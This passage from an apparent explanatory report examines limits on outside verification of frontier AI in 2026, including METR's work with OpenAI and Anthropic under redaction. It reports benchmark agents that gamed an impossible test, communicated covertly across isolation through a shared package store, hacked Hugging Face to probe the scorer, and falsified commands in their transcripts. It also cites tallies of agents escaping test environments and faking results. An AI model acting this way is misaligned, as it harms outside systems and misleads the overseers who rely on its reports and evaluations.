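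Secrecy did limit what METR's readers could check. METR judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, partly because of the long-term trend and partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR said that their review had not changed its conclusions, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

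### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit known software flaws. During the test, hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

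About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because the benchmark's makers had misjudged whether a flaw was exploitable, and had begun looking for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to generate the code that proves success, but in their written reasoning they assumed that an automatic scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

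Nobody could have established this from outside. Hugging Face's engineers could see a break-in, but the reason for it was in about 1,300 transcripts on OpenAI's computers. The investigators also found that about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications, in which an agent had made one command look like another. A company that published only a summary of its logs might have missed or omitted them.

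OpenAI set the terms of the investigation:

- It chose the dates and the questions. Earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans to fix the problem were outside the scope.
- It first invited the researchers for two days and then had them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps.
- It could redact anything that wasn't public. It let them quote 30 passages of raw reasoning, although their private report had more than 100, and removed some figures to protect its intellectual property.
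- METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

The researchers could describe these terms and state whether important information was missing. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they had noted it. They also acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that a harsh report might discourage others from inviting investigators. This concern affected some of their editing judgements, but they stood by their findings.

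Some of the gaps arose not from OpenAI's actions but because the transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The Decoder reported that METR has since asked for more access in serious cases, including permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results.

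### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It used about two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed some 15 employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Until then, the public had known about such speedups mainly from developers' own figures.

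METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR judged that the rate had about doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

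METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. In April, Anthropic had attributed the speed-up in its scores to human researchers. Both may be right, because METR thought that other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since. METR gave little weight to the most dramatic evidence, informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

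Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that the material was commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster, which would increase the risks (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify.

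Redaction did not prevent METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of Anthropic's August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Full publication would not have settled the question either. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to read it too. Nobody has a test that separates the effect of AI assistants from the effects of better ideas, more staff or lucky experiments. A direct test would need two similar research groups, one with AI assistance and one without, to work on the same problem for months. No company is likely to pay for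 that.

### What outsiders could not establish

Four gaps remained for a reader with no clearance and no contacts in the industry.

| What was missing | Main cause | Nearest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of closed 2026 models | Company secrecy | Epoch AI's data-centre estimates |
| What undisclosed models could do | Company secrecy | METR's assessments inside companies |
| How far AI had automated AI research | No good test, and company secrecy | METR's estimate for Anthropic and OpenAI's own figures |
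| Results of classified tests | State secrecy | Tests of the same models by others, including UK AISI |

A model's training compute is the number of chips, multiplied by the operations each can do per second, the fraction of that speed the company achieves, and the number of seconds. Suppose satellite images suggest that a site holds 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the company uses them all for 100 days at 40 percent of full speed, it performs about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. If it uses half of them for 30 days, it performs about 5 × 10²⁵. The thresholds in Biden's order and in California's law fall between these two figures, so even the best outside estimate may not show whether a model exceeds them, though the company knows. Anthropic gave METR its figures on compute, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but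 the public has to trust METR on this.

Outsiders knew a little more about undisclosed models than they had a year earlier. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. The autumn assessment revealed that Anthropic had three unreleased models, which it finished training between July and October. METR knew them as Models 2, 3 and 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The public did not learn what these models could do. The blogger Zvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one jump in progress at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That reading no longer fits when the unreleased models are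 included.

State secrecy was the main cause of only one gap, the missing results of classified tests. Outsiders can fill some of it by testing the same models once they are on sale, but they can't check whether the official tests are sound. A classified hacking benchmark could easily have the same problem METR had with Sol, since OpenAI's agents tried hard to cheat on ExploitGym, which is also a hacking benchmark. If government testers count cheating as success, they may designate a model that shouldn't be designated, and if they count it as failure, they may miss one that should be. METR published all three of its values, so readers could see how much the result depended on that choice, but no one outside the government knows which rule the NSA uses.
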